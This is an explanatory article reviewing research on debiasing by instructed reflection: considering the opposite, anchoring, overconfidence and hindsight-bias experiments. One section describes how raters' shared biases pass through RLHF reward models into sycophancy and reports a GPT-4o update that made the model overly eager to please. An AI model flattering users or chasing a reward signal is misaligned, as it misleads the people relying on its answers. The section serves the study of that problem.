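# Debiasing by instructed reflection: considering the opposite, the outside view and debiasing training

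## What instructed reflection is and how its success is measured

Instructed reflection means telling people what to consider before they make a judgment, in order to reduce errors. For example, a reviewer rating answers written by an AI system reads one about the side effects of a drug, finds it clear and confident, and is about to give it 85 points out of 100. Before entering a rating, however, the reviewer must write on the form two reasons why the answer may be wrong. The reviewer writes that the answer gives no source for its main figure and that it deals with adults although the question was about a child, and then rates it 60.

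Psychologists have studied instructions like this one since about 1980. The fall from 85 to 60 does not show that the instruction worked, because 85 may have been the right rating for the answer. To call the change an improvement, we need a standard for the right rating and some idea of what rating the reviewer would have ended up giving without the form.

### Bias, debiasing and reflection

A bias is a systematic error that pushes judgments in a predictable direction away from a stated standard. Reviewers are biased if they rate fluent answers, on average, ten points higher than a careful check of the facts would support. A reviewer who rates one answer ten points too high and the next ten points too low, with no pattern, is inaccurate but not biased, and this scatter is usually called noise. Some psychologists instead define bias by its cause. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research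 Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe it as the undue influence of irrelevant information, and Hahn and Harris (2014) compare several such psychological definitions with the statistical one. The definitions mostly cover the same cases, but they differ when an irrelevant influence pushes a judgment towards the truth.

Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce a bias. Some interventions change the information people see, as when an employer removes photographs from job applications. Instructed reflection instead tells people how to think about the same information. One common instruction is to consider the opposite, which means generating reasons why one's present belief might be wrong or another answer might be right. Another is to take an outside view, which means starting from how similar cases turned out.

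People can receive the instruction when they make a judgment or in a course beforehand. Axt and To distinguish strategies that people apply directly to the judgment at hand from training, which changes a person's abilities in the hope that the person will carry them into new situations. A prompt has to be present every time, and people have to answer it in earnest. The effects of training have to last for weeks after the course, and trainees have to notice, without a cue, that a new problem calls for what they learned. An immediate test is therefore a fair measure of a prompt but a poor measure of a course's value.

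### Why shared errors matter when ratings train an AI system

The reviewer in the example is an overseer, a person whose judgments of an AI system's output are used to train, correct or approve it. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs and record which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

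Random differences in raters' errors tend to cancel over many comparisons, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors in a common direction do not. The reward model learns these errors as if they were part of what people want, and training against that model can then enlarge them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain among raters who work under the same conditions causes such errors, but this is still a hypothesis. The general mechanism has more support. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four, and they describe ordinary RLHF on such data as collapsing towards the biased preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions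 under which annotators' biases make a model more inclined to endorse what its user already believes. Irving and Askell (2019) had feared a similar amplification of weak judges' biases in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

Something similar seems to have happened in a public product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, one of several changes that may together have caused the problem.

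*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a set of ratings can depend on who supplies it. In two RLHF datasets, raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That does not settle which verdicts were right, but it rules out treating the inconsistency as random noise that averages out.

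### What a person needs in order to correct a judgment

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out four conditions a person must meet to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. The person must be aware of the bias, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgment accordingly. Later writers sometimes merge awareness with knowledge of direction and size, and so count three conditions.

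Being aware of a bias does little by itself to reduce it. In the experiments of *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between colours with advice from several sources and were told how reliable each source was. Some sources were right only half the time and so carried no information, but participants followed them anyway and accurately reported doing so. Motivation is also hard to supply from outside. According to Axt and To, the evidence that financial incentives reduce bias is weak. A person who thinks a bias is justified may even choose to act on it more, a possibility that *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* raises for prejudice.

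Knowing the size of a bias is probably the hardest requirement. Wilson and Brekke surveyed studies that warned people about an influence and, in a passage that Econlib (2010) reproduces, reported that people corrected fully, too little, too much or not at all. In one of their examples, which concerns priming, an earlier task brings an idea such as kindness to mind, and people then rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they correct in the right direction but often go too far, rating the stranger as less kind than they would have without priming.

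People's ability to adjust for a bias is limited because they are poor judges of which remedies work. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) described six interventions to 902 people and asked which would reduce favouritism towards good-looking applicants in a mock admissions task. They then tested all six on a further 6,292 participants. Two worked, and fewer than 1% of the first group had chosen exactly those two. Someone who notices a bias and devises their own remedy is therefore likely to choose badly, which is the main argument for telling people which method to use.

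The reviewer's form meets only some of these conditions. It supplies a method and a hint that the first rating may be too high, but it doesn't indicate whether two good objections should lower that rating by five points or twenty-five.

### Measuring a change in bias

When the right answer is known, a group's bias is its average judgment minus that answer. Often it isn't known, so researchers introduce an influence that should make no difference and measure how far it shifts people's judgments. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues used this design in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* to study hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. They gave 52 psychology students and 49 professionals a half-page case about a man who had killed his mother, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, his risk of reoffending at the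 time of his release. A baseline group read only the case. A second group also learned that the man later committed a violent offence. A third group learned this too, but was instructed to disregard it because nobody could have known it at the time.

The bias is the gap between the second group and the baseline, and the instruction's success is the share of that gap that the third group closes. The students showed the bias and the instruction reduced it, but the professionals showed no significant bias to remove. With only 16 to 19 students in each condition, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The baseline group is still worth including, because without it nobody could tell whether the instructed group had stopped short of the unbiased rating or gone past it.

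Studies use different scales, so reviewers of the literature convert results into a standardised effect, usually written d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the mean bias scores of the uninstructed and the instructed group, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, pooled across both. Suppose uninstructed reviewers overrate fluent answers by 12 points on average, instructed reviewers by 7, and s is 10. Then d = (12 − 7) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average instructed reviewer is less biased than about 69% of the uninstructed ones. A variant of d, called g, corrects it downward for small samples, by about 4% with 20 participants in total.

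A d of 0.5 does not show how much bias remains. The reviewers here still score 7 points too high, but an instruction that reduced a 5-point bias to zero would give the same d. The value also depends on how much people's scores vary. If the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same five-point improvement would give d = 1.0. The measure is useful for comparing studies, but one needs the remaining bias in points to decide whether a rating is now good enough.

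### Why a smaller bias need not mean a more accurate judgment

Let J be a reviewer's rating of one answer and T the rating that the answer deserves. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(J − T)²] = (E[J] − T)² + Var(J)

The first part is the square of the bias, which is the distance between the average rating and the right one. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the ratings scatter around their average. (The formula comes from writing J − T as the sum of J − E[J] and E[J] − T, squaring it and taking the average. The cross term vanishes because J − E[J] averages zero.) An instruction can reduce one part while increasing the other.

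The invented figures below are for an answer that deserves 60. Under one instruction, reviewers give reasons why the answer may be wrong. Some think of serious objections and others of trivial ones, so their ratings spread out. Under the other, reviewers use a detailed scoring guide, which makes them agree more closely on the same inflated rating.

| | Average rating | Standard deviation | Squared bias | Variance | Error, one reviewer | Error, mean of 25 reviewers |
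|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 70 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 104 |
| Reasons why wrong | 64 | 14 | 16 | 196 | 212 | 23.8 |
| Scoring guide | 70 | 6 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 101.4 |

Listing reasons cuts the bias from 10 points to 4 but leaves the single reviewer slightly less accurate than before. The scoring guide leaves the bias unchanged and removes about a third of the error. The ranking reverses in the last column because averaging 25 independent ratings divides the variance by 25 but leaves the bias unchanged, so listing reasons, the worst instruction for one reviewer, is by far the best for the panel. Whether bias or noise matters more to an organisation therefore depends on whether it acts on single ratings, as when one person approves an AI's output, or pools many, as in training.

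For yes-or-no decisions, Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, also distinguish lowering the total number of errors from lowering the share that favours one group. If a committee makes 40 wrong decisions and 30 of them favour attractive applicants, an intervention that changes the split to 20 and 20 removes the bias, but the committee still makes 40 wrong decisions.

Training that warns people about bias can improve their forecasts mainly by reducing noise. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. The organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial that told them to consider similar past cases, average several predictions, and beware of overconfidence and other biases. Error was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the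 outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Among people working alone, the score was 0.21 without the tutorial and 0.19 with it. Relative to the untrained group's score, the reduction in noise lowered error by 6.2% and the reduction in bias lowered it by 0.8%, although removing all the bias would have lowered it by 33%.

A course designed for debiasing had worked mainly by making forecasts steadier. However, the statistical model counts overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The 6.2% may therefore include some of what a psychologist would call debiasing.

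### What the control group has to do

Every figure so far compares an instructed group with another group, and its meaning depends on what the other group did. The most common comparison is with people who receive no instruction. It shows whether adding the instruction helps, but it doesn't separate the instruction's effect from that of everything that comes with it, including extra time on the task and the suspicion that the experimenter wants a different answer. That suspicion is a real threat because participants tend to assume that anything an experimenter mentions is relevant, as *Moral contamination* notes of its own studies. For example, a reviewer told to list faults may lower the rating just to please the experimenter.

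When researchers tell the control group to be as unbiased as possible, both groups know that bias is at issue and have the same reason to avoid it, but only the reflection group has a method. Lord, Lepper and Preston included this comparison in their 1984 experiments on considering the opposite. The groups still differ in time and effort, because writing two reasons takes longer than reading one sentence of advice.

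The remaining remedy is to give the control group an equally long task with different content, such as summarising the answer before rating it, or simply to make people wait. This is a strict test because a delay alone can reduce bias. Axt and colleagues cite earlier work on their admissions task in which a forced delay of 4.5 seconds, with no guidance on what to think about, reduced discrimination and raised accuracy. Only 26% to 36% of their own forecasters thought a delay would help. If a pause helped a reviewer as much as writing two objections, writing them would waste the reviewer's time, and a study without an equal-time control could not detect this. The forecasting tutorial had only an untrained control group, and the hindsight study had no comparison group of students given a different instruction, so neither study shows how much of the benefit came from the specific thoughts that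 the instruction prescribed.

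## The first experiments on considering the opposite

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports one of the earliest tests of considering the opposite. It compared people who wrote down a reason against their own answer with people who wrote down a reason for it. Both groups had a similar amount to write, so the comparison roughly controls for time spent, which the forecasting and hindsight studies did not do.

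### Reasons for and against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues studied overconfidence, which means being surer of one's answers than one's accuracy warrants. In the earlier research they reviewed, people who put their chance of being right at 90% were right only about 75% of the time, and people who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people settle on an answer and then think mainly of evidence in its favour. If so, making people write down evidence against their answer should reduce their overconfidence.

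They recruited 73 volunteers through a student newspaper in Oregon and gave them general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions that counted, participants chose an answer and wrote down the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that it was right. For the next ten, they first listed in a table all the reasons they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, which took about three minutes per question.

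Without the table, the 68 people with usable data gave an average probability of 72.0% and got 62.9% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With the table, they gave an average of 69.7% and got 66.9% right, so their overconfidence was 2.8 points. The Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. The first score is barely better than the 0.25 that a person would get by guessing at random and always writing 0.5. More correct answers accounted for 4.0 points of the 6.3-point drop in overconfidence and lower confidence for the other 2.3, although the rise in correct answers was not statistically significant on its own.

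Koriat and colleagues also calculated a calibration error:

C = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − cₖ)²

Here nₖ is the number of answers that people gave a probability of pₖ, cₖ is the share of those that were right, and N is the total number of answers. If people gave every answer a probability of 0.90 and 75% were right, C would be (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225. The table of reasons reduced C from 0.022 to 0.005, which the researchers called one of the best results they had ever observed.

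This first experiment could not show which reasons had helped, and practice might explain the improvement because everyone had answered the ordinary questions first. In a second experiment, 200 new volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they did a short writing task between choosing an answer and stating a probability. One group wrote the best reason for their choice, another the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

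| Reason requested | People analysed | Overconfidence, without and with the task (points) | Calibration error, without and with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. This counts against practice as an explanation, because this group had as much practice as the others. It also counts against effort, as Koriat and colleagues pointed out, although people found contradicting reasons harder to produce. Of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left those 11 out, but the improvement in calibration remained significant when they put them back.

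A single contradicting reason removed about 30% of the overconfidence, compared with about 70% for the full table. The 30% reduction was not statistically significant, although the fall in calibration error was.

The results for people who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason do not clearly support the usual summary that only contradicting reasons work. Their calibration error fell by 0.006, the same amount as in the contradicting group, but the fall was not significant. The researchers also compared each group only with its own earlier answers. A further group of 44 people gave a reason for each answer before choosing, and this group did not improve at all. Asking for both kinds of reason may be less effective because, when people had also written a supporting reason, their contradicting reason was seldom independent of it and sometimes only qualified it. An overseer whose form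 asks for one strength and one weakness of an AI's answer might likewise write that the answer is thorough but a little long.

### Judging evidence about the death penalty

Koriat and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in earlier work on hindsight bias. Fischhoff had found in 1977 that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. That same year, Slovic and Fischhoff greatly reduced it by having people write how they would have explained an outcome that did not occur. These results came from different experiments, so they allowed only an indirect comparison between exhorting people and giving them a procedure. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston compared the two directly. They proposed that several biases arise from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, which Francis Bacon had already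 described.

Their experiment on social issues used a task that Lord had developed with Lee Ross and Lepper in 1979. Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* describes the original in detail. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students then read criticisms of each study and rated how well it was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

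Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 on average and the other study −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for this tendency to judge evidence to be better when it agrees with one's own view. The measure of bias is the gap between the two ratings, which was 3.1 points for supporters and 1.8 points in the opposite direction for opponents.

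Whether the whole gap is an error depends on the standard. A person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist would suspect a measurement that broke a well-tested law. Lord, Lepper and Preston assumed a stricter standard, that the quality of a method doesn't depend on its results. They told some participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. Those who considered the opposite showed less bias than those who were only asked to be fair.

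### Testing a guess about someone's personality

The other experiment in the 1984 paper examined how people look for evidence. In the usual version of this task, a participant chooses questions from a list to find out whether a stranger is an extravert. People tend to choose questions such as what the stranger would do to liven up a dull party. Almost anyone can give an outgoing answer to that, so an introvert who answers it will sound like an extravert. Asking what the stranger dislikes about loud parties would let an introvert reveal their introversion. Researchers measure the bias by how far the chosen questions lean towards the trait being tested.

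Lord and colleagues induced people to consider the opposite in two ways. One was an explicit instruction, as in the death penalty example. The other used materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. For instance, a sheet describing the typical introvert would remind a participant who is testing for extraversion that the stranger may not be an extravert. In this experiment too, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than asking people to be fair did.

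The main strength of the work is that two such different tasks gave similar results. Rating a study and choosing a question have little in common, except that people do both badly when they consider only the possibility they already have in mind. The size of the advantage is much less certain because the samples were small. The two experiments had about 150 participants in total, according to a library record of Lord and colleagues' paper, and the researchers divided them among several conditions.

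### What a request for fairness leaves out

Asking people to be fair appeals to what Axt and To call the desire to be unbiased, but the 1984 result suggests that a lack of this desire was not participants' main problem. A supporter of capital punishment who reads a weak study with a welcome result may sincerely try to be fair, look for flaws, think of few, and conclude that the study is sound. Asking what they would have said about the same study if its result had been unwelcome brings the missing flaws to mind.

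The 1984 comparison rules out good intentions as the explanation more convincingly than it rules out extra thought, because considering the opposite also takes more time and effort. The group that gave supporting reasons in Koriat and colleagues' study helps to rule out extra thought, but only for overconfidence about trivia, not for political judgment.

A third kind of instruction asks people to justify their judgment but doesn't tell them which side to think about. Christensen and Moynihan asked members of the public and Danish local politicians to write an argument for their interpretation of some policy data. The requirement reduced the influence of political attitudes among the public but increased it among the politicians, who then relied less on the data. People asked for reasons can give only those that support their view, and politicians have more practice at doing this than most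 people.

### Did participants guess what the researchers wanted?

Lord and colleagues argued that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. They described the instruction to be unbiased as more "demand-laden," meaning that it made the researchers' wishes more obvious. If participants had simply been complying, those told to be unbiased should have improved at least as much as those told to consider the opposite.

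That argument deals with the wish to comply, but a willing participant must also know which answer the experimenter wants. "Be unbiased" doesn't say which ratings to change, and an instruction to look for contrary reasons might. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who both worked on the 1980 study, raised this possibility with MacGregor in *Categorical Confidence*. They observed that few procedures had reduced overconfidence and that the successful ones seemed to be directive. Those procedures may have suggested to people how to change their probabilities without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

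Some of the 1980 data fit this reading well. Koriat and colleagues checked whether confidence depended on the strength of the reasons that people had listed in the first experiment. Strength and confidence correlated at 0.66 for the first reason in favour of the chosen answer, −0.02 for the first reason against it, and 0.00 for the first reason in favour of the rejected answer. People who wrote a strong objection were, on average, no less confident than people who wrote a weak one or none. The researchers concluded that having to produce contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide how sure to be of each answer. Simply hinting that people should be less sure would produce much the same pattern.

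Other results are hard to explain by a hint. In the first experiment, participants filled in a table with reasons for and against both answers, which did not obviously call for lower numbers. Most of the improvement there came from more correct answers, which a hint about confidence could not produce, though chance may account for the extra correct answers. In the death penalty task, participants who took the instruction as a hint to be harsher and marked down both studies equally would have left the gap between them unchanged. To close the gap, they had to treat the two studies more alike, which participants told to be fair were also asked to do. When the materials alone suggested the opposite, participants had no instruction to take a hint from.

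Guessing is therefore a poor explanation of the 1984 results but a more plausible one for the short version of the 1980 task. Including questions on which people are underconfident could settle the matter. On those questions, people who weigh contrary reasons properly should become no less accurate, while people who have merely taken a hint to report lower confidence will do worse.

### Replications and later tests

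No one seems to have directly replicated either 1984 experiment, or tested the same instruction on political or moral beliefs in a preregistered study, where researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This is surprising, given how many later debiasing programmes have borrowed the instruction.

Guess and Coppock replicated the bias that the instruction was meant to correct when they repeated the 1979 procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that supported their view 3.24 points higher for quality than the one that opposed it, and opponents favored the study on their side by 2.81 points. The original gaps were 3.1 and 1.8.

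The 1979 study also reported attitude polarization, in which people on each side said that their views had become more extreme after reading the mixed evidence. The online participants said the same. But every participant in the original study had read the same mixture, so it couldn't show how they would have responded to different evidence. When Guess and Coppock varied the evidence at random, people moved towards it whatever their politics. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each report in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. Considering the opposite therefore has to correct slanted judgments of a study's quality, but there may be no real polarization for it to prevent.

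*What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports the clearest null result among the closest recent tests. In a simulated police investigation, 293 participants rated the guilt of an innocent suspect. Some were told to try to falsify their belief, some to concentrate on the evidence instead of on a particular suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the ratings more accurate. Most participants passed the checks on whether they had followed the instructions, so inattention is an unlikely cause. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have been too brief to disturb an established bias, or so demanding that people fell back on intuition. The instruction to falsify a belief has a similar aim to the 1984 instruction, but it leaves people to work out how to do it.

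Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *‘Consider the Opposite’*, preregistered an experiment with 132 university students. Some had no training, some only watched a video explaining the strategy, some also practised it, and some practised and received feedback. Those who received feedback did better than the others on problems involving confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It made no difference whether the feedback explained the reasoning or only gave the right answer. The test given before the training was unreliable, which weakens the experiment. The result suggests that watching an explanation of the strategy may not be enough, even immediately before attempting the problems.

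Wason's rule-discovery task resembles the personality experiment, in which people chose questions for a stranger, but participants have no personal stake in the answer. They see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. Most propose triples such as 8, 10, 12, which agree with their first guess and so cannot show that it is too narrow. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (2025), participants trained to think in opposites found the rule significantly more often. Trying 6, 4, 2, for example, gives information that 8, 10, 12 cannot.

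Recent experiments on political beliefs have asked people to argue for the other side, which demands more than considering that they might be wrong. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend either their own position or the opposing one, in a debate or in writing, while other participants judged how well they did. Defending the opposing position reduced hostility towards opponents and brought ideological positions closer together. Neither outcome measures accuracy, because moving towards the middle makes people less biased only if the middle is nearer the truth.

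It may also matter whether people argue from their own perspective. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in total, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker asked people to generate arguments against their own attitudes (abstract reproduced in Lewis, 2019, *Questionable decisions*). Those who did so while taking the perspective of someone who held the opposing view changed their minds less. Lord and colleagues instead asked participants what they themselves would have thought of the same study with a different result.

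Researchers who reuse the 1984 instructions don't always keep the two separate. *AI assessment changes human behavior*, a preregistered study with 2,321 participants, asked one group to write down why their expectations about an algorithm that assesses job candidates might be wrong. The same paragraph told them to imagine being "as unbiased as possible", in the role of a judge or juror. In 1984 that wording belonged to the rival instruction, so any change in this group could be due to either one.

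## Why generating counterarguments changes a judgment

The early experiments showed that people judge differently after thinking of reasons against their first answer, but did not show why. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the new judgment should be more accurate.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a manager has been thinking about why a project will finish on time and puts the chance at 80%. A colleague asks for reasons it might be late, and the manager lowers the estimate to 60%.

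One explanation is that the question brought neglected evidence to mind, such as the main supplier closing for two weeks in May. If so, a serious obstacle should lower the manager's estimate a lot and a trivial one hardly at all. The estimate should usually become more accurate if the evidence is true and the manager had given it too little weight.

Alternatively, the manager may have averaged two estimates. If the reasons for finishing on time suggest an 80% chance and the reasons for finishing late suggest 40%, the midpoint is 60%. This helps only if the true chance is near the midpoint. If the project is well run and has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the manager has moved further from the truth.

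It is also possible that the manager just became less certain. After arguing both sides, they may no longer know what to think and so move their answer towards the middle of the scale. That would make overconfident people more accurate, but it would make anyone with good grounds for a strong opinion less accurate.

| Explanation | Where the judgment should end up | Confidence in the new judgment | When accuracy improves |
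|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected evidence | Wherever the fuller evidence points | High | People had overlooked true, relevant evidence |
| Splitting the difference | Midway between the two answers considered | High | The truth is closer to that midpoint than to the first judgment |
| Uncertainty | Near the middle of the scale | Low | The first judgment was too extreme |

### Car experts who argued against a price

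Much of the evidence comes from research on anchoring, in which a number people see first pulls their later estimates toward it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below a number that a wheel of fortune had apparently produced. People's own estimates then averaged 45% when the number was 65 and 25% when it was 10. Later researchers found that neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings reduced the effect.

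Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, argued that anchors work through selective accessibility. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first considers whether it might cost exactly that, and searches their memory for facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. These facts are then the easiest to recall when they make their own estimate, which comes out too high. Thinking of reasons against the anchor should bring to mind the facts they overlooked, such as the prices of small cars.

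To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, each with more than five years' experience. Posing as a customer, he asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 marks, and others about 2,800. He asked whether his figure was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. Between these two questions, he told half of the experts that a friend thought the figure was too high (or too low) and asked what reasons there were against his figure.

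| Price suggested (marks) | Average estimate, no reasons requested | Average estimate, reasons against the price requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons reduced the gap by two-thirds. The reduction was statistically significant, although there were only 15 experts in each group.

Politeness could explain part of this. A mechanic may hesitate to tell a customer that a car is worth much less than the customer thinks, and being asked for reasons against the price may make this easier to say. Mussweiler and colleagues pointed out that a higher estimate would not offend a customer who had suggested 2,800 marks, yet giving reasons also raised those estimates. The influence of the customer's friend is harder to rule out. Experts who gave reasons had also heard that this friend thought the price was wrong,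 which might have moved their estimates even if they had thought of no reasons.

If the reasons themselves changed the estimates, experts who gave more of them should have moved further from the suggested price. Among experts who heard a price of 5,000 marks, those who gave more reasons tended to make lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39, which fell just short of significance). Among those who heard 2,800 marks, experts who gave more reasons should have made higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.23 and not significant. The researchers suggested that these experts thought the low price was reasonable and so found little to say against it. They gave 1.33 reasons on average, compared with 2.67 for the high price.

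The experiment measured the gap between groups, not accuracy, but the estimates can be compared with an independent expert's valuation of the car, which was 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Giving reasons brought both averages closer to the selling price, from 263 marks away to 170 in the high group and from 780 to 517 in the low group. But it moved the high group's average further from the buying price, from 937 marks away to 1,370. Whether giving reasons improved accuracy therefore depends on which price is used, and the selling price is probably the better standard because the customer had asked what the car should sell for.

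### Arguments add a pull of their own

In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events, including Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election. The students first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, having read that these numbers were chosen at random. Some then listed three arguments for the event, some listed three against it and some listed none.

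Arguments for the event raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguments against it lowered them by almost as much. But the difference between estimates made after high and low anchors was not significantly smaller among students who listed arguments. The arguments had added a second effect without weakening the anchor's, and a second effect reduces the bias only if it works in the opposite direction and is about the right size. Students who argued against the high anchor gave estimates 0.38 standard deviations below those of students who argued against the low one. This reverses the usual order, but with about ten students in each group, it may be chance.

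Arguments that agreed with the anchor also moved estimates. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people think of such arguments anyway. That idea would explain why supporting reasons changed so little in Koriat and colleagues' study of overconfidence. An experiment by Chapman and Johnson, which Mussweiler and colleagues describe, fits that idea better. People compared the chance of a Republican president with the last two digits of their social security number. The number influenced the estimates of people who gave no reason or one reason that agreed with it, but not the estimates of people who gave one reason against it.

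Mussweiler and colleagues considered their method easier than other corrections because people don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. But in both experiments, the researchers supplied the direction by telling people which side to argue. The students' results suggest that the size of the bias matters too, since three arguments may shift a judgment more than the anchor did.

### Do anchors really bring matching facts to mind?

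No one appears to have published a preregistered replication of the car experiment. Researchers have instead tested the theory behind it, with mostly discouraging results. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports five attempts to repeat a finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000). None of the five experiments produced evidence for selective accessibility.

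*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes a more direct test. People compared a category with an anchor and then named an example from the category. According to the theory, someone who has just considered a high price for a car should be more likely to name an expensive model. The anchor did not have this effect.

Some evidence does favour the theory. The theory implies that an anchor should have no effect if the final question already brings the same information to mind. Bahník and Strack (2016) found this in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*.

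The failed tests concern how anchors bias estimates, not whether counterarguments reduce the bias. Even if an anchor works by changing what people take a high or low number to mean, for example, a counterargument could still supply a fact they had overlooked. The failures do weaken the claim that considering the opposite reverses the process that caused the error.

### Any plausible alternative may do

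When a question has only two answers, people's judgments move towards the middle whether they are splitting the difference, becoming uncertain or weighing more evidence. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, separated these causes by using questions with more than two answers. They studied the explanation bias, the tendency to think something more likely after explaining how it might happen.

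In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had made two risky and two cautious choices on a test. Some students explained why risk-taking might go with success, others why it might go with failure, and others why it might make no difference. Some then explained another of these possibilities. Finally, all the students rated the relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.24.

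| Relationship explained | Average rating | Average expected from splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Negative only | 5.87 | – |
| None only | 8.10 | – |
| Positive only | 10.12 | – |
| Negative and none | 8.24 to 8.46 | 7.0 |
| Positive and none | 8.38 to 8.57 | 9.1 |
| Positive and negative | 8.69 to 8.93 | 8.0 |

(The ranges cover the two orders in which students gave their explanations, and the last column is the average of the two single-explanation ratings.)

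Students who explained two relationships gave much the same rating as those who explained nothing, whichever pair they explained. This counts against splitting the difference, which predicts that ratings would differ between pairs. It also counts against uncertainty as an explanation, because the ratings stayed significantly above the midpoint of 7. Students who explained two relationships were as confident as the others and hedged about as often when they justified their ratings. They were also just as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had.

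Hirt and Markman concluded that when people explain a second possibility, they realize the outcome is less predictable than they thought, and so imagine further possibilities on their own. This resembles the neglected-evidence explanation, except that people construct new scenarios instead of only recalling facts.

Their second experiment, with 548 students, tested whether recall was enough. Students read about two school football teams and explained a close or a convincing win by one of them. Some then explained the other kind of win by the same team. These students' memories still favoured that team, but their predictions no longer did. Their recall and predictions had an average correlation of −0.11, compared with 0.36 among students who explained a single result. Removing the bias from predictions therefore did not require a balanced memory of the evidence or considering the opposite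 result, a win by the other team.

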